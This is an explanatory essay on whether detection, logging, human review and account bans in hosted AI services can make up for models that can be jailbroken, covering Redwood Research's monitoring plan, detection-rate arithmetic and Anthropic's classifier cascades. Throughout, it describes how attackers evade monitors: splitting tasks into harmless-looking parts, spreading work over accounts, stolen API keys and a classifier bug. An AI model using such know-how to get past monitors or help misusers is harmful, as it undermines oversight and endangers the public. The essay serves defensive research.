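# Can detection across a whole AI service make up for models that can be jailbroken?

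## Average-case and worst-case robustness in a hosted model

A hosted AI model runs on computers that its provider owns or rents. Users send requests through a chat window or an application programming interface (API), but they never get a copy of the model itself. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models work this way. Unlike a textbook publisher, the provider can read what each customer asks, keep a record of it, and cut the customer off.

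Providers use these powers against misuse, which is when a person uses a model to do harm, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. (A model can also take harmful actions that no user asked for. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post on the safeguards for its GPT-6 Astra model, treats that as a separate pathway with its own protections.) Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and some users try to get around the refusals. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model or its safeguards allow something the developer built them to refuse.

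A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of forbidden answers, is much more useful to an attacker than a narrow one, which unlocks a single behaviour. In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic was most concerned about universal jailbreaks that draw detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a dangerous field. The company pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, according to its February 2026 risk report.

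Nobody has solved this problem. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, an essay by the nonprofit AI safety group Redwood Research from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 2, described ten years of slow progress against such attacks. Models have improved since. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still does not refuse about one in twelve.

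### Two meanings of "robust"

Whether 91.5% is good depends on which kind of robustness matters. Average-case robustness is how rarely a model gives harmful help over a stated distribution of requests or attacks. A model is worst-case robust if no input within an attacker's reach makes it give harmful help.

Suppose a tester collects 1,000 attack prompts, and exactly one works. If h(x) is the chance that prompt x gets harmful help, the average of h(x) over the collection is 0.001, so the model is 99.9% robust on average. The largest value is 1, so in the worst case the model is not robust at all.

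An attacker cares about worst-case robustness because he can revise his prompt after each refusal until one works. Finding that prompt may take him a thousand attempts, but he can then reuse it. If the jailbreak is universal, it also works on his next hundred questions, and he can pass it on to people who could never have found it themselves. For this reason, Anthropic pays contractors to watch for black markets in jailbreaks.

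Testers can measure robustness between the average case and the worst case by limiting how many attempts an attacker gets. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, reports both average-case results and results under such a budget. One test measures the share of a fixed set of adversarial prompts that the model refuses. In another, automated attackers converse with the model and adjust to its replies, and the model succeeds at a budget of n attempts only if it avoids unsafe help in all n. The two measures differ greatly even with a crude attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of success, the 99.9% model would withstand all of 100 attempts about 90% of the time and all of 1,000 attempts about 37% of the time. An attacker who learns from each refusal should succeed more often.

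Readers also need to know who wrote the prompts to interpret an average score. OpenAI's fixed set consists of prompts written by attacker models that were instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so those earlier models were bound to score badly. OpenAI warns that those scores do not represent real traffic. To check that Astra had not only learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that it had kept out of training. The same model would have a far better average on prompts from ordinary customers and a worse one on prompts from a determined specialist.

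Smaller changes also affect measured robustness. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) put standard harmful questions to several models in ten languages. The models usually resisted requests for harassment but did worse on cybercrime and misinformation. English was the safest language for the open models in the study but one of the least safe for Anthropic's Sonnet. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures robustness relative to the computing effort an attacker spends, found that safety training helped unevenly across ten categories of harm, with the largest gains in expert advice and disinformation. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) tested three attacks on seven models, holding each attack fixed while varying the target's operating state. The success rate rose substantially in some states and fell in others.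 A single robustness percentage is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will resist a particular attacker, and a provider that relies on one is assuming that its attackers resemble its test set.

### One request, from account to ban

In a hosted service, the model is one part of a safeguard system, meaning everything that stands between a user and harmful help. Several of the other parts are classifiers, separate models that read a request or an answer and give a score for whether the service should block or flag it. The table shows one request passing through a service that has every stage, although real services leave some out.

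| Stage | What it has to go on | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Payment details, past record, sometimes proof of identity | Admit the user, turn the user away, or limit access |
| Input classifier | The request, and perhaps earlier turns of the conversation | Block the request before the model answers, or flag it |
| Model | The conversation | Answer, answer in part, or refuse |
| Output classifier | The answer, often with the request beside it | Withhold the answer or cut it off, or flag it |
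| Stored log | Requests, answers, times and the account behind them | Keep the evidence; it stops nothing by itself |
| Later review | Logged exchanges, including a user's earlier ones | Judge whether the user is misusing the service |
| Action on the account | The result of the review | Slow, pause or ban the user, or tell the police |

OpenAI describes its own arrangement in similar terms, as trained refusals, then classifiers, then offline detection and disrupting threats. It also uses what it learns about an account to adjust the earlier stages. For accounts it rates as higher risk, Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests, and the monitoring systems use more context.

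Anthropic has relied more on real-time classifiers, at least for chemical and biological weapons. These read inputs and outputs and block the answers that a weapons project would need. In May 2025 the company also planned to look for jailbreaks in use by running more powerful classifiers offline, where they can take longer because nobody is waiting for a reply. By February 2026 it had "de-emphasized" that measure because the results were not actionable enough to make it a priority. This weakens the case that later detection can make up for a weak model, though it concerns one company and one field of harm. Anthropic still investigates and removes users. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025.

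Each stage also protects only the traffic that passes through it, so a classifier's measured accuracy does not apply to conversations that bypass it. Anthropic exempts some customers from its blocking classifiers after manual vetting, because biologists have legitimate reasons to ask about pathogens; one life sciences company can use up to 10,000 such exemptions. Other gaps are harder to justify. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 disclosed that the filters had not covered contractors' conversations for eleven months.

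### Stopping an answer and catching a person

A service can block a harmful answer without catching the person who asked for it, or catch the person after the answer has gone out. The model and the real-time classifiers do the blocking, and they have to decide in the time a customer will wait. After a block, the person is still on the service and has learned that one wording failed, which helps in searching for one that works.

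If a user jailbreaks the model, the service must rely on logging, review and action on his account to catch him. These can work more slowly than the model and draw on a longer history. They cannot take back an answer he has already read, but they can deny him all later ones. That helps a great deal if his project needs hundreds of answers, but not if he needed only the first.

The two jobs also need different thresholds. Redwood Research suggests that a provider might be able to afford human review of only the most suspicious 0.2% of requests, yet could automatically reject the most suspicious 2% or send them to a weaker model that could not help much. It makes sense to reject requests more freely than to ban users, because an honest user who is wrongly rejected loses one answer rather than a whole account. Redwood Research acknowledges, however, that visible rejections give an attacker some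 feedback.

### The claim and its five conditions

The argument that detection can make up for weak models relies mostly on catching people. Redwood Research proposed it for providers that cannot stop jailbreaks. The provider would use several models to monitor all traffic to a dangerous capability, have human experts audit the most suspicious exchanges, and permanently ban anyone the audit finds seeking a weapon or attempting a jailbreak. Redwood Research argues that, with these measures, neither the main model nor the monitors need to be more robust than GPT-4 or Claude 2 were, because an attacker who needs many answers has to avoid detection every time.

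Detection reduces how much robustness the provider needs, but it does not make the model robust. A prompt that worked before the provider installed its monitors still works afterwards. The attacker now gets only some answers before a ban, instead of as many as they like. Redwood Research itself says that more robust models would still help considerably, and it presents the plan as something for others to test.

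In such a system, average-case robustness can also help the provider detect attackers. An attacker who searches by trial and error against the 99.9% model leaves hundreds of failed attempts in the provider's log, and the monitors in Redwood Research's plan look for attempted jailbreaks as well as dangerous subjects. The attacker can avoid this by practising on a different model and bringing over only the attacks that work. *Risk Under Pressure* measured attacks transferred in this way and found that the risk rose over the first steps and then levelled off, even with more computing. The level it reached depended on the quality of the attack and the robustness of the target, so the target's own robustness still matters when the attacker practises elsewhere.

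Worst-case robustness still matters, but it now applies to the whole system. An attacker would have to find a method that jailbreaks the model and also evades every monitor, repeatedly, until their project is finished. The claim that this is much harder than jailbreaking the model alone rests on five conditions. Where one of them fails, preventing misuse again depends on the model's own refusals.

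1. Hosted access. The attacker must have to go through the provider. Redwood Research says plainly that its plan does nothing about models that people can run for themselves, and an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, has no provider in the middle to keep a log. The same goes for a stolen copy of a closed model.

2. Many requests needed. For biological weapons, the essay assumes that an attacker needs at least hundreds of requests and possibly thousands, on the view that a model helps by giving the equivalent of many hours of expert advice. Its author adds that he is not a biosecurity expert. He also mentions the rival possibility that between one and thirty very good answers would be enough, which he doubts but calls a possible crux.

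3. Detection chances that do not all fail together. If a disguise that fools the monitor once fools it every time, a hundred requests give the provider hardly more protection than one. Redwood Research would therefore combine monitors that differ from one another. Some would rest on different underlying models, some would read only the request or only the answer, and some would work from a random paraphrase, so that an attacker could not easily tune one input to defeat them all.

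4. Action in time. A flag that waits in a queue protects nobody. The essay suggests pausing users who have many requests awaiting human audit. Delay is a real problem on current services: Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations that the company disrupted, describes criminals who used one stolen API key for roughly three weeks to attack further organisations.

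5. Accounts that are costly to replace. A ban matters only if the banned person cannot be back the same afternoon under another name. Redwood Research would ask for a passport before giving access to a model with strong biological knowledge, but it accepts that a provider might not be able to demand this of everyone who uses its main service. Anthropic's 1.45 million bans are a count of accounts, and the figure does not reveal how many of the people behind them came back. Stolen keys weaken the condition further, since the account that the provider shuts down belongs to the victim and the thief can move on to the next key.

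## The argument that many chances of detection are enough

The argument began as a comment on a blog post, *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (O'Gara, 2023). In it, Aidan O'Gara urged AI safety researchers to work more on resisting jailbreaks, because a jailbroken model might one day help someone build a biological weapon. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed with almost all of the post but thought O'Gara underestimated what a provider could do with weak models. Greenblatt expanded his comment into the essay on managing catastrophic misuse, which he published in January 2024 with contributions from his colleague Buck Shlegeris (Greenblatt, 2024).

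### A detector that fails most of the time

O'Gara worried that a monitor is one more machine learning model, which attackers can fool just as they fool the model it watches. In 2023, Zou and colleagues built an automated attack that made GPT-4 misbehave on 46.9% of attempts and Claude 2 on 2.1%, and Shah and colleagues succeeded 61.0% of the time against Claude 2 by prompting it to adopt a different persona. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, an older paper that O'Gara cites, examined ten published methods of detecting attacks, and new attacks beat all ten.

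A provider could have people read everything instead, but that is expensive. O'Gara assumed that a ChatGPT Plus subscriber, who pays $20 a month, sends 300 requests a month and that a human reader needs 15 seconds for each. The provider would pay $6.25 per subscriber each month at wages of $5 an hour, and $18.75, nearly the whole subscription, at $15 an hour. An automated filter that could safely discard 99% of requests would cut this cost by 99%. But he wrote that attacks often beat detectors in 50% or even 100% of attempts, so an unreliable filter would save money only by letting more misuse through.

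Greenblatt replied that a single catch is enough to end a long project. On this view, an attack that beats the monitor half of the time is very bad, because somebody who needs 100 answers has practically no chance of getting them all without being caught. If he beats the monitor 95% of the time, he still finishes less than 1% of the time. At 100% he always finishes, so the dispute is about how close to 100% a competent attacker can get.

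Greenblatt also doubted that the published success rates applied, because researchers who attack a detector can usually try again after each failure. Someone attacking a service that bans people gets fewer chances to learn. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026), a later paper on monitoring hosted models, formalizes a similar assumption. Its attacker never finds out whether the monitor flagged a request, so practice does not improve his chance of evading detection.

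O'Gara accepted much of this. He thought that a model like Claude 2 could probably already flag 5% of dangerous requests while flagging no more than one harmless request in 1,000. He still feared that attacks would improve, especially against models that accept images, until they beat monitors more than 95% of the time. Greenblatt answered that a monitor can usually recognise dangerous biology from the text of the answer alone, so some monitors could ignore images. Neither could point to a test of such a system, and nobody had publicly built one. As far as O'Gara knew, Anthropic did not yet ban Claude users who attempted misuse.

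### The plan for biology

The attackers in Redwood Research's biology plan are a small team who want to commit bioterrorism but are not top experts. Without a model's advice, they would get stuck while trying to make their weapon, as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo perhaps did.

In Greenblatt's plan, the provider first removes biology from the model's training data, particularly synthetic biology and virology, and checks that the resulting model knows little about the subject. Some customers need help with biology, so the provider trains a second version on the removed data and offers it through a separate endpoint, an interface to which customers send requests. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) calls removing knowledge "shaping" a model's capabilities and controlling access to them "gating". Greenblatt's plan shapes the main model and gates the biology model.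 *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) develops a related idea, in which the provider sorts content into categories and gives sensitive material only to users authorised to see it.

Customers of the biology endpoint have to pass an identity check, which makes it hard to open a second account and possible to prosecute them. The endpoint also costs much more than the ordinary one, perhaps five times as much. The higher price pays for the monitoring and encourages people to use the ordinary model when they can, so the monitors have less harmless traffic to sort through.

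The biology model gets some training to refuse questions about bioterrorism, but Greenblatt does not consider this training essential. He relies on the varied monitors, which he calls an ensemble. The provider might remove random parts of the text before a monitor reads it, which makes the monitor harder to fool but worse at its ordinary work. To save money, the provider could run a random selection of the monitors on each request. It could also give some monitors the user's earlier requests, background and stated reason for wanting access, and might train them on secret information about biological risks.

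In the human audit, experts read perhaps the most suspicious 1% of exchanges. They might also read a random sample, or at least a few exchanges from every user. If they find evidence of bioterrorism, the provider bans the user, refers him to the FBI, and considers suing him for breach of contract. It may also temporarily ban his close associates.

Redwood Research suggests some optional measures. The biology endpoint could reject requests that do not look like biology, in case an attacker disguises a question so well that the monitors miss its subject. An automated quick response system could read forums where people share jailbreaks, test the latest ones and generate new training examples for the classifiers. A person would approve each update, and the provider would have to keep attackers from poisoning the system with misleading examples.

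The provider tests the system with a red team, a group of friendly attackers that includes experts in biology and in language models. The team knows the general design but not necessarily every detail, and can practise on a mock-up it builds from open models. The system passes if the provider has a very high probability of catching the team when it sends about 50 varied bioterrorism requests. Greenblatt would repeat the test with several teams.

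### The plan for cybercrime

Thousands or tens of thousands of people already hack for a living. Unless a model is far better at it than they are, it adds to the harm mainly by making their labour cheaper. The provider can therefore let some criminals succeed as long as it keeps the total harm down. Greenblatt guesses that a provider could tolerate up to 100,000 harmful requests if it wants to hold the damage below $100 million, or an average of $1,000 per request. He doesn't explain how he reached this estimate, and it may be far off.

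| | Biology | Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider must prevent | One team finishing a weapon | Too much crime in total |
| Harmful requests that would do it | Hundreds, possibly thousands, from one team | More than about 100,000 from all users together |
| Where the capability is | A separate endpoint | The main model |
| Identity check | Required | Desirable, but perhaps not possible |
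| Automated monitoring | An ensemble, or a random part of it, on every request | Cheap monitors on every request, costlier ones on a random sample and on suspicious requests |
| Human audit | The most suspicious 1%, or 0.1% in the worked example | The most suspicious 0.01% |
| Response if misuse grows | Close the endpoint or make detection more reliable | Estimate the damage and require identity checks above a threshold |

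Even a weak monitor can help limit volume. If it catches one harmful request in 20, a criminal who keeps going will send 20 on average before the provider closes his account. Ten thousand criminals with one account each would then send about 200,000 harmful requests, twice Greenblatt's ceiling. A monitor that caught one in ten would bring the total down to the ceiling. However, these figures assume that criminals don't replace banned accounts, and one who replaces every banned account can keep sending harmful requests.

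The monitoring would cover the provider's main service, so privacy concerns could block it. Redwood Research would redact some user information before an audit, but it thinks users of powerful models should not expect their requests to be private, just as they would not expect emails to a contractor to be private. Fine-tuning, in which customers train the model further on their own data, complicates both plans because it could give the model knowledge that the monitors lack. The provider might allow fine-tuning only under large corporate contracts.

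### The arithmetic of repeated chances

Let d be the per-request detection rate, the chance that the provider flags one harmful request and acts against the user. The attacker escapes on that request with probability 1 − d. Suppose that his requests are independent, so that an escape on one makes an escape on the next neither more nor less likely. He then escapes on two requests with probability (1 − d)² and on all n requests with probability (1 − d)^n. The chance that the provider catches him before he finishes is

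P(caught) = 1 − (1 − d)^n

In Redwood Research's worked example, experts can review the most suspicious 0.1% of requests to the biology endpoint. Nearly all requests are harmless, so this amounts to a false positive rate of 0.1% per request. The monitors flag 5% of a competent attacker's requests, and he needs 100 answers. Since 0.95^100 is about 0.006, he gets all 100 without being caught 0.6% of the time. Half of all such attackers would be caught by their 14th request. But more than one in five would get 30 answers, so the example is much less reassuring if 30 are enough.

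The 5% is the share of dangerous exchanges that must lead to a ban, so it depends on every step from the flag onwards. If the experts recognised only half of the dangerous exchanges that reached them, the monitors would have to flag 10% of all dangerous exchanges. A ban that comes after the hundredth answer counts as a miss.

When d is small, (1 − d)^n is close to e^(−nd), so the result depends almost entirely on n times d. A provider that wants to catch 99% of attackers needs a detection rate of 5% if each attacker must make 90 requests, but only 1% if each must make about 460. The red-team test is stricter than the worked example. With d at 5%, the provider would catch a team within 50 requests 92% of the time, and raising that to 99% would take a detection rate of almost 9%.

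Researchers have measured detection rates much higher than 5%. In *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a monitor that judged attacks by their effect on the model's answers caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful output. It also flagged 1% of harmless inputs, ten times the rate in Greenblatt's example. His 5% is meant for a competent attacker, who would disguise an attack to get past the monitor, so a high detection rate on a collection of jailbreaks does not show that 5% is a safe assumption.

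### When two hundred groups try

Greenblatt himself objects that if more than 200 people try to build weapons, one of them may get lucky. If 200 groups try independently and the system stops each one 99.4% of the time, about 1.2 groups should escape on average. The chance that none escapes is 0.994^200, or about 30%, so the chance that at least one does is about 70%.

His answer is a rule that the provider must shut the biology endpoint or make detection much more reliable if more than three FBI investigations into attempts to build biological weapons with its models are open at once. In his original comment, he proposed spending more on human review until the probability of failure was five times lower. For a project of 100 requests, a small increase in d, from 5% to 6.5%, is roughly enough. But if all 200 groups still tried, the chance that at least one escaped detection would be about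 21%.

Closing the endpoint works better, at least in theory. If the groups come one after another and the provider closes the endpoint as soon as a fourth investigation opens, there is about a 2.4% chance that at least one group escapes before the provider has caught four others. If all 200 groups started on the same day, their first requests would lead to about ten detections, and the provider could close the endpoint long before any group finished. Both results assume that the provider can act immediately.

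A provider may hesitate to close a service that honest customers need, and a government may make the decision instead. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the US government used its export-control powers to restrict access to Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos models after concerns about a jailbreak. Anthropic could not reliably verify which users were US persons, so it had to restrict access for everyone. Willison (2026) called the situation a mess and complained that decision-makers without technical knowledge looked ready to ban any model that helps people secure their code. Under Greenblatt's rule, a provider can keep the endpoint open and promise better detection instead of closing it, and a provider under commercial pressure will probably prefer that.

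### Attackers whom the monitors never flag

All these figures assume that the requests are independent, and this is the assumption I would trust least.

 

Suppose that 10% of attackers have a method that the monitors never flag. The average detection rate is still 5% if the monitors flag 5.6% of the other attackers' requests. Attackers with the hidden method always finish, however many requests they need, and about 0.3% of the others finish by luck. Altogether 10.3% of attackers finish, some 17 times as many as the formula predicts. With 200 groups, that means about 21 succeed instead of 1.2.

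The table gives the share of attackers whom the provider catches. The average detection rate per request is 5% in every column.

| Harmful requests needed | All attackers face the same 5% | 10% of attackers are never flagged | 95% are never flagged, 5% always |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 39% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 85% | 5% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 90% | 5% |
| 500 | almost 100% | 90% | 5% |

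A provider that knows only its average rate cannot tell which column describes its service. Differences between attackers always make the formula too optimistic for projects of more than one request, because (1 − d)^n is a convex function of d. Attackers who are harder to detect than average gain more chance of escaping detection than the others lose. Differences between one attacker's requests have the opposite effect. If he has to send some risky requests along with the safe ones, he is slightly more likely to be detected than if every request carried the average risk, since one blatant question can expose an otherwise careful project.

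Attackers probably differ greatly in how easily they are detected. Monitors that share a weakness will all miss the same disguise. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, found that detectors struggle when an attacker splits a harmful task into harmless-looking parts, so an attacker who does this may face a low d throughout. Others may spread a project over many accounts, so that no single account sends all n requests. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) addresses this problem.

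*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) cites a test in which a monitor running on Claude Opus 4.6, at a false positive rate of 1%, missed 20 of 40 attacks in all ten trials. This suggests that the monitor may never catch some attacks, but ten trials cannot prove it. An attack with a 5% chance of detection per trial would escape ten independent trials about 60% of the time, and ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take about 60 trials without a catch. The benchmark's own attacks did much worse, with at most 5 of 40 evading detection.

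Random audits offer some protection because disguising a request doesn't change its chance of being drawn. *IMMACULATE* (2026) uses random audits to check whether a provider secretly runs a cheaper model than it sells, and treats a 1% detection rate per request as sufficient. If Greenblatt's experts read a random 1% of requests, they would see at least one of an attacker's 100 requests 63% of the time. If they read 0.1%, that would fall to about 10%. They would also have to recognise the request as part of a weapons project, which is difficult if it looks harmless by itself.

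A quick response system could make hidden jailbreak methods less useful over time. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested one version of this idea. They took one successful example of each of several jailbreak strategies, had a language model write many variants, and retrained an input classifier on them. The success rate of the original strategies fell by a factor of more than 240, and that of modified versions by a factor of more than 15. But the experiment assumed that the provider could recognise a jailbroken answer after sending it. If a provider's monitors never flag a method, it may have no example to train on.

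Greenblatt's rule about open investigations has the same weakness. Less skilled attackers, if they are also using the service, will trigger the rule, and closing the endpoint will stop the skilled ones too. But if all the attackers have a working method, no investigation opens, and the provider has no reason to think anything is wrong.

### The effect on honest users

The formula for catching attackers also applies to honest customers. At a false positive rate of 0.1% per request, a biologist who sends 1,000 harmless requests has a 63% chance that an expert will review at least one of them, if false positives occur at random. Someone who studies dangerous viruses should expect more reviews. Being reviewed doesn't mean being banned, but the experts have to clear many innocent people. If the endpoint handled a million requests, 100 of them from one attacker, the experts would read about 1,000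 harmless exchanges and five of the attacker's.

O'Gara suggested that researchers simulate a company's monitoring problem with a dataset of a trillion requests, 100 of them malicious. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, reviewers would have to check about a billion harmless requests. The separate endpoint keeps this workload down.

Honest users who resemble attackers also limit how high d can be. Suppose a share π of harmless requests look exactly like the attacker's. A monitor that flags the attacker's requests with probability d must flag these just as often, so its false positive rate α is at least π times d. This means d can be at most α/π. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) proves a bound of this form for groups of accounts working together to copy a model, where hundreds of students with the same homework deadline can look like a coordinated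 group. In Greenblatt's example, α is 0.1%, so a detection rate of 5% requires that at most 2% of harmless requests look exactly like the attacker's. The share could be higher on an endpoint used mostly by biologists. The provider could then hire more reviewers or give the monitors more information about each user.

Dorn, commenting on the essay, pointed out that customers can also leave. A student engineering virus DNA for vaccines might accidentally trigger the monitors and temporarily lose access. That student would prefer a competitor with weaker safeguards and might even pay more for it, so companies have an incentive to ignore risks. Dorn suggested offering biology students refunds and prizes for finding jailbreaks, which would give them a reason to put up with a stricter service.

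### Later replies

Another commenter accepted the plan for the near term but doubted it would last. The commenter argued that once models surpass human experts, even a few answers might be dangerous, and governments that can already hire experts would have a reason to attack the models. Greenblatt agreed but expected that AI might have transformed the world by then. For a narrow tool that designs proteins or viruses, he hoped a person could screen every request, though he still found the prospect scary. Greenblatt added the essay's caveat about open-weight models after a commenter who evaluates models for biological risk called them the hard part.

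Providers have since had to make real plans of this kind. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now said their most powerful models might substantially help extremists create biological weapons, so the companies could no longer argue that these models were safe because they lacked that ability. He thought OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence for their safeguards, though not a complete case for safety. He found almost no information about Google DeepMind's safeguards and called xAI's claims dubious.

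The plans he rated best rely mainly on classifiers, whereas Greenblatt relied on catching and banning people. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* lists three parts: making the system harder to jailbreak, detecting jailbreaks, and improving the defences over time. Google DeepMind's aim is closer to Greenblatt's. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the goal of misuse monitoring is to identify anyone trying to gain dangerous capabilities and respond before they can use them to cause severe harm. By that standard, a provider can succeed even if a jailbreak extracts some answers.

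## Classifiers that check each exchange

The accuracy of classifiers affects both how many harmful answers a service blocks and the detection rate in Greenblatt's formula. Anthropic has described in detail how it builds its classifiers and how people get past them. In June 2026 it had to defend them to the US government, which forced one of its models offline after a single bypass.

### Training from written rules

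In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a list of plain-English rules, which they called a constitution. Their rules on chemical weapons permit explaining high-school chemistry but forbid explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. The list needs permitted subjects as well as forbidden ones, because otherwise the classifier blocks too many harmless questions.

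The researchers then had a model without refusal training write questions and answers in every category. They translated and paraphrased these examples, wrapped some of them in known jailbreaks, and had a model invent new attacks. They added harmless text collected from contractors and trained language models on the whole set to score text as harmful or harmless. When Anthropic worries about a new danger, it can write a new rule and generate examples without waiting for real attacks.

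The system has an input classifier and an output classifier. After each token (a word or part of a word) that the model writes, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the service cuts the answer off. Users see text immediately because the service doesn't have to check the full reply before showing it.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (plausibly 3,200 to 7,400). They tried to get the prototype to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody found a single method that got all ten answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. One report seemed to succeed, but the tester had benefited from a bug that let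 through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

The researchers replayed a sample of the testers' prompts to see how much each safeguard contributed. The prompts succeeded 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% of the time against one trained to refuse. Adding the input classifier cut the success rate to 2%, and also adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%. The starting rate was low, probably because many testers had reworded the questions until they were no longer very dangerous. Even so, refusal training stopped very few of these attacks, and the classifiers stopped most of the rest.

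Sharma and colleagues also estimated what this would mean for a real weapons project, using a formula much like Greenblatt's. If a project has N steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer to each, his chance of getting detailed answers to all of them is 0.6^N, or 0.6% for ten steps. They call the model illustrative, and it treats the steps as independent and equally hard. The test results suggest that the steps aren't equally hard, since more than 30 reports contained a useful answer to the easiest question and only four contained one to the hardest.

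### Choosing a threshold

The provider sets the threshold that a classifier's score must reach before the service acts. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more honest users. For a second version of their system, which covered only chemical weapons, Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false positives. On multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs, the classifiers could raise the share refused by at most 0.5 percentage points. The limit was 5% for both single questions and a set of harmless questions that sound harmful.

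The resulting system blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds not included in its training, compared with 14% for the model alone. It needed 23.7% more computing and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 customer conversations, or about 19 conversations. Refusals rose more for chemistry questions than for the average question. With the broader rules used for the prototype, the false positive rate was about 1.74%. Biologists and chemists therefore face most of the added refusals, and an average over all customers understates the burden on them.

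The best threshold also depends on what happens to a flagged exchange. A provider that refuses everything it flags has to flag sparingly, but one that only sends flagged exchanges to a second, better classifier can flag a hundred times as many.

### A cheap check first

The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is built around that second option. It addresses a weakness in the older design, which attackers had learned to exploit by disguising requests and answers so that each looked harmless when read without the other. These disguises also make the model less accurate. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. But the gap between those two results suggests that attackers could find other disguises that reduce accuracy less.

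The remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It cost 50% more to run than the older pair, so the researchers put a smaller classifier in front of it, an arrangement called a cascade. The smaller classifier reads all traffic and passes about 10% of it to the larger one, and only the larger one can refuse.

In the final version, the first check is a linear probe. While a model writes, it computes long lists of internal numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe takes the activations at token t, written ψ_t, and turns them into a score with one weighted sum:

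z_t = W·ψ_t + b

Training sets the weights W and the constant b. The probe needs very little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers calculated that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

Training a probe to judge unfinished text is awkward, because the label applies to the whole exchange and a harmful exchange may begin innocently. A naive probe would learn to be suspicious of the innocent part. The researchers first average the score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't trigger a refusal. They then weight the error at each token by

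w_t = exp(z_t) / (sum of exp(z_k) over all tokens k)

where z now stands for the averaged score. Tokens that the probe considers harmless get almost no weight, so it can call the innocent opening innocent without penalty. A confident false alarm gets a large weight, which is appropriate when a single flag ends the answer.

In the production version, the probe watches every exchange and passes 5.5% of them to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

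z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran this system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal. Out of a million requests, about 55,000 would go to the second check and 500 would be refused. Some of the flagged requests were presumably real attempts at misuse, so the false positive rate should be a little lower than 0.05%.

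The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail that an unprotected model gives.

| System | Computing cost, with the older pair as 100% | Share of production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
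| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The savings are large and easy to verify, but the gain in robustness is less certain because testers found few vulnerabilities. At the oldest system's rate, they would have found three or four in 198,000 attempts on average, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards partway through the series of tests. No tester in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for either cascade, and those who attacked the final system spent about 1,736 hours on it. According to a footnote, however, experts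 outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the earlier cascade, after much effort and with automated tools.

These tests also show that attackers trigger many refusals while searching for a jailbreak. Testers kept their accounts no matter how often the classifiers stopped them, and the researchers counted only attempts by people who were refused more than 5% of the time. A service that reviewed accounts with repeated refusals could probably have banned these people long before they found a jailbreak. Once an attacker has a method that works, though, the refusals stop, so the provider's best chance to catch him with these tools is before he really begins his project.

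### When two layers miss the same attack

In a cascade, the second check examines only the exchanges that the first one flags. If the first flags 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, together they catch 93%, slightly fewer than either alone. A cascade saves money, but to catch more harmful exchanges, a provider needs layers that can each block an exchange on their own, so that an attack has to get past all of them.

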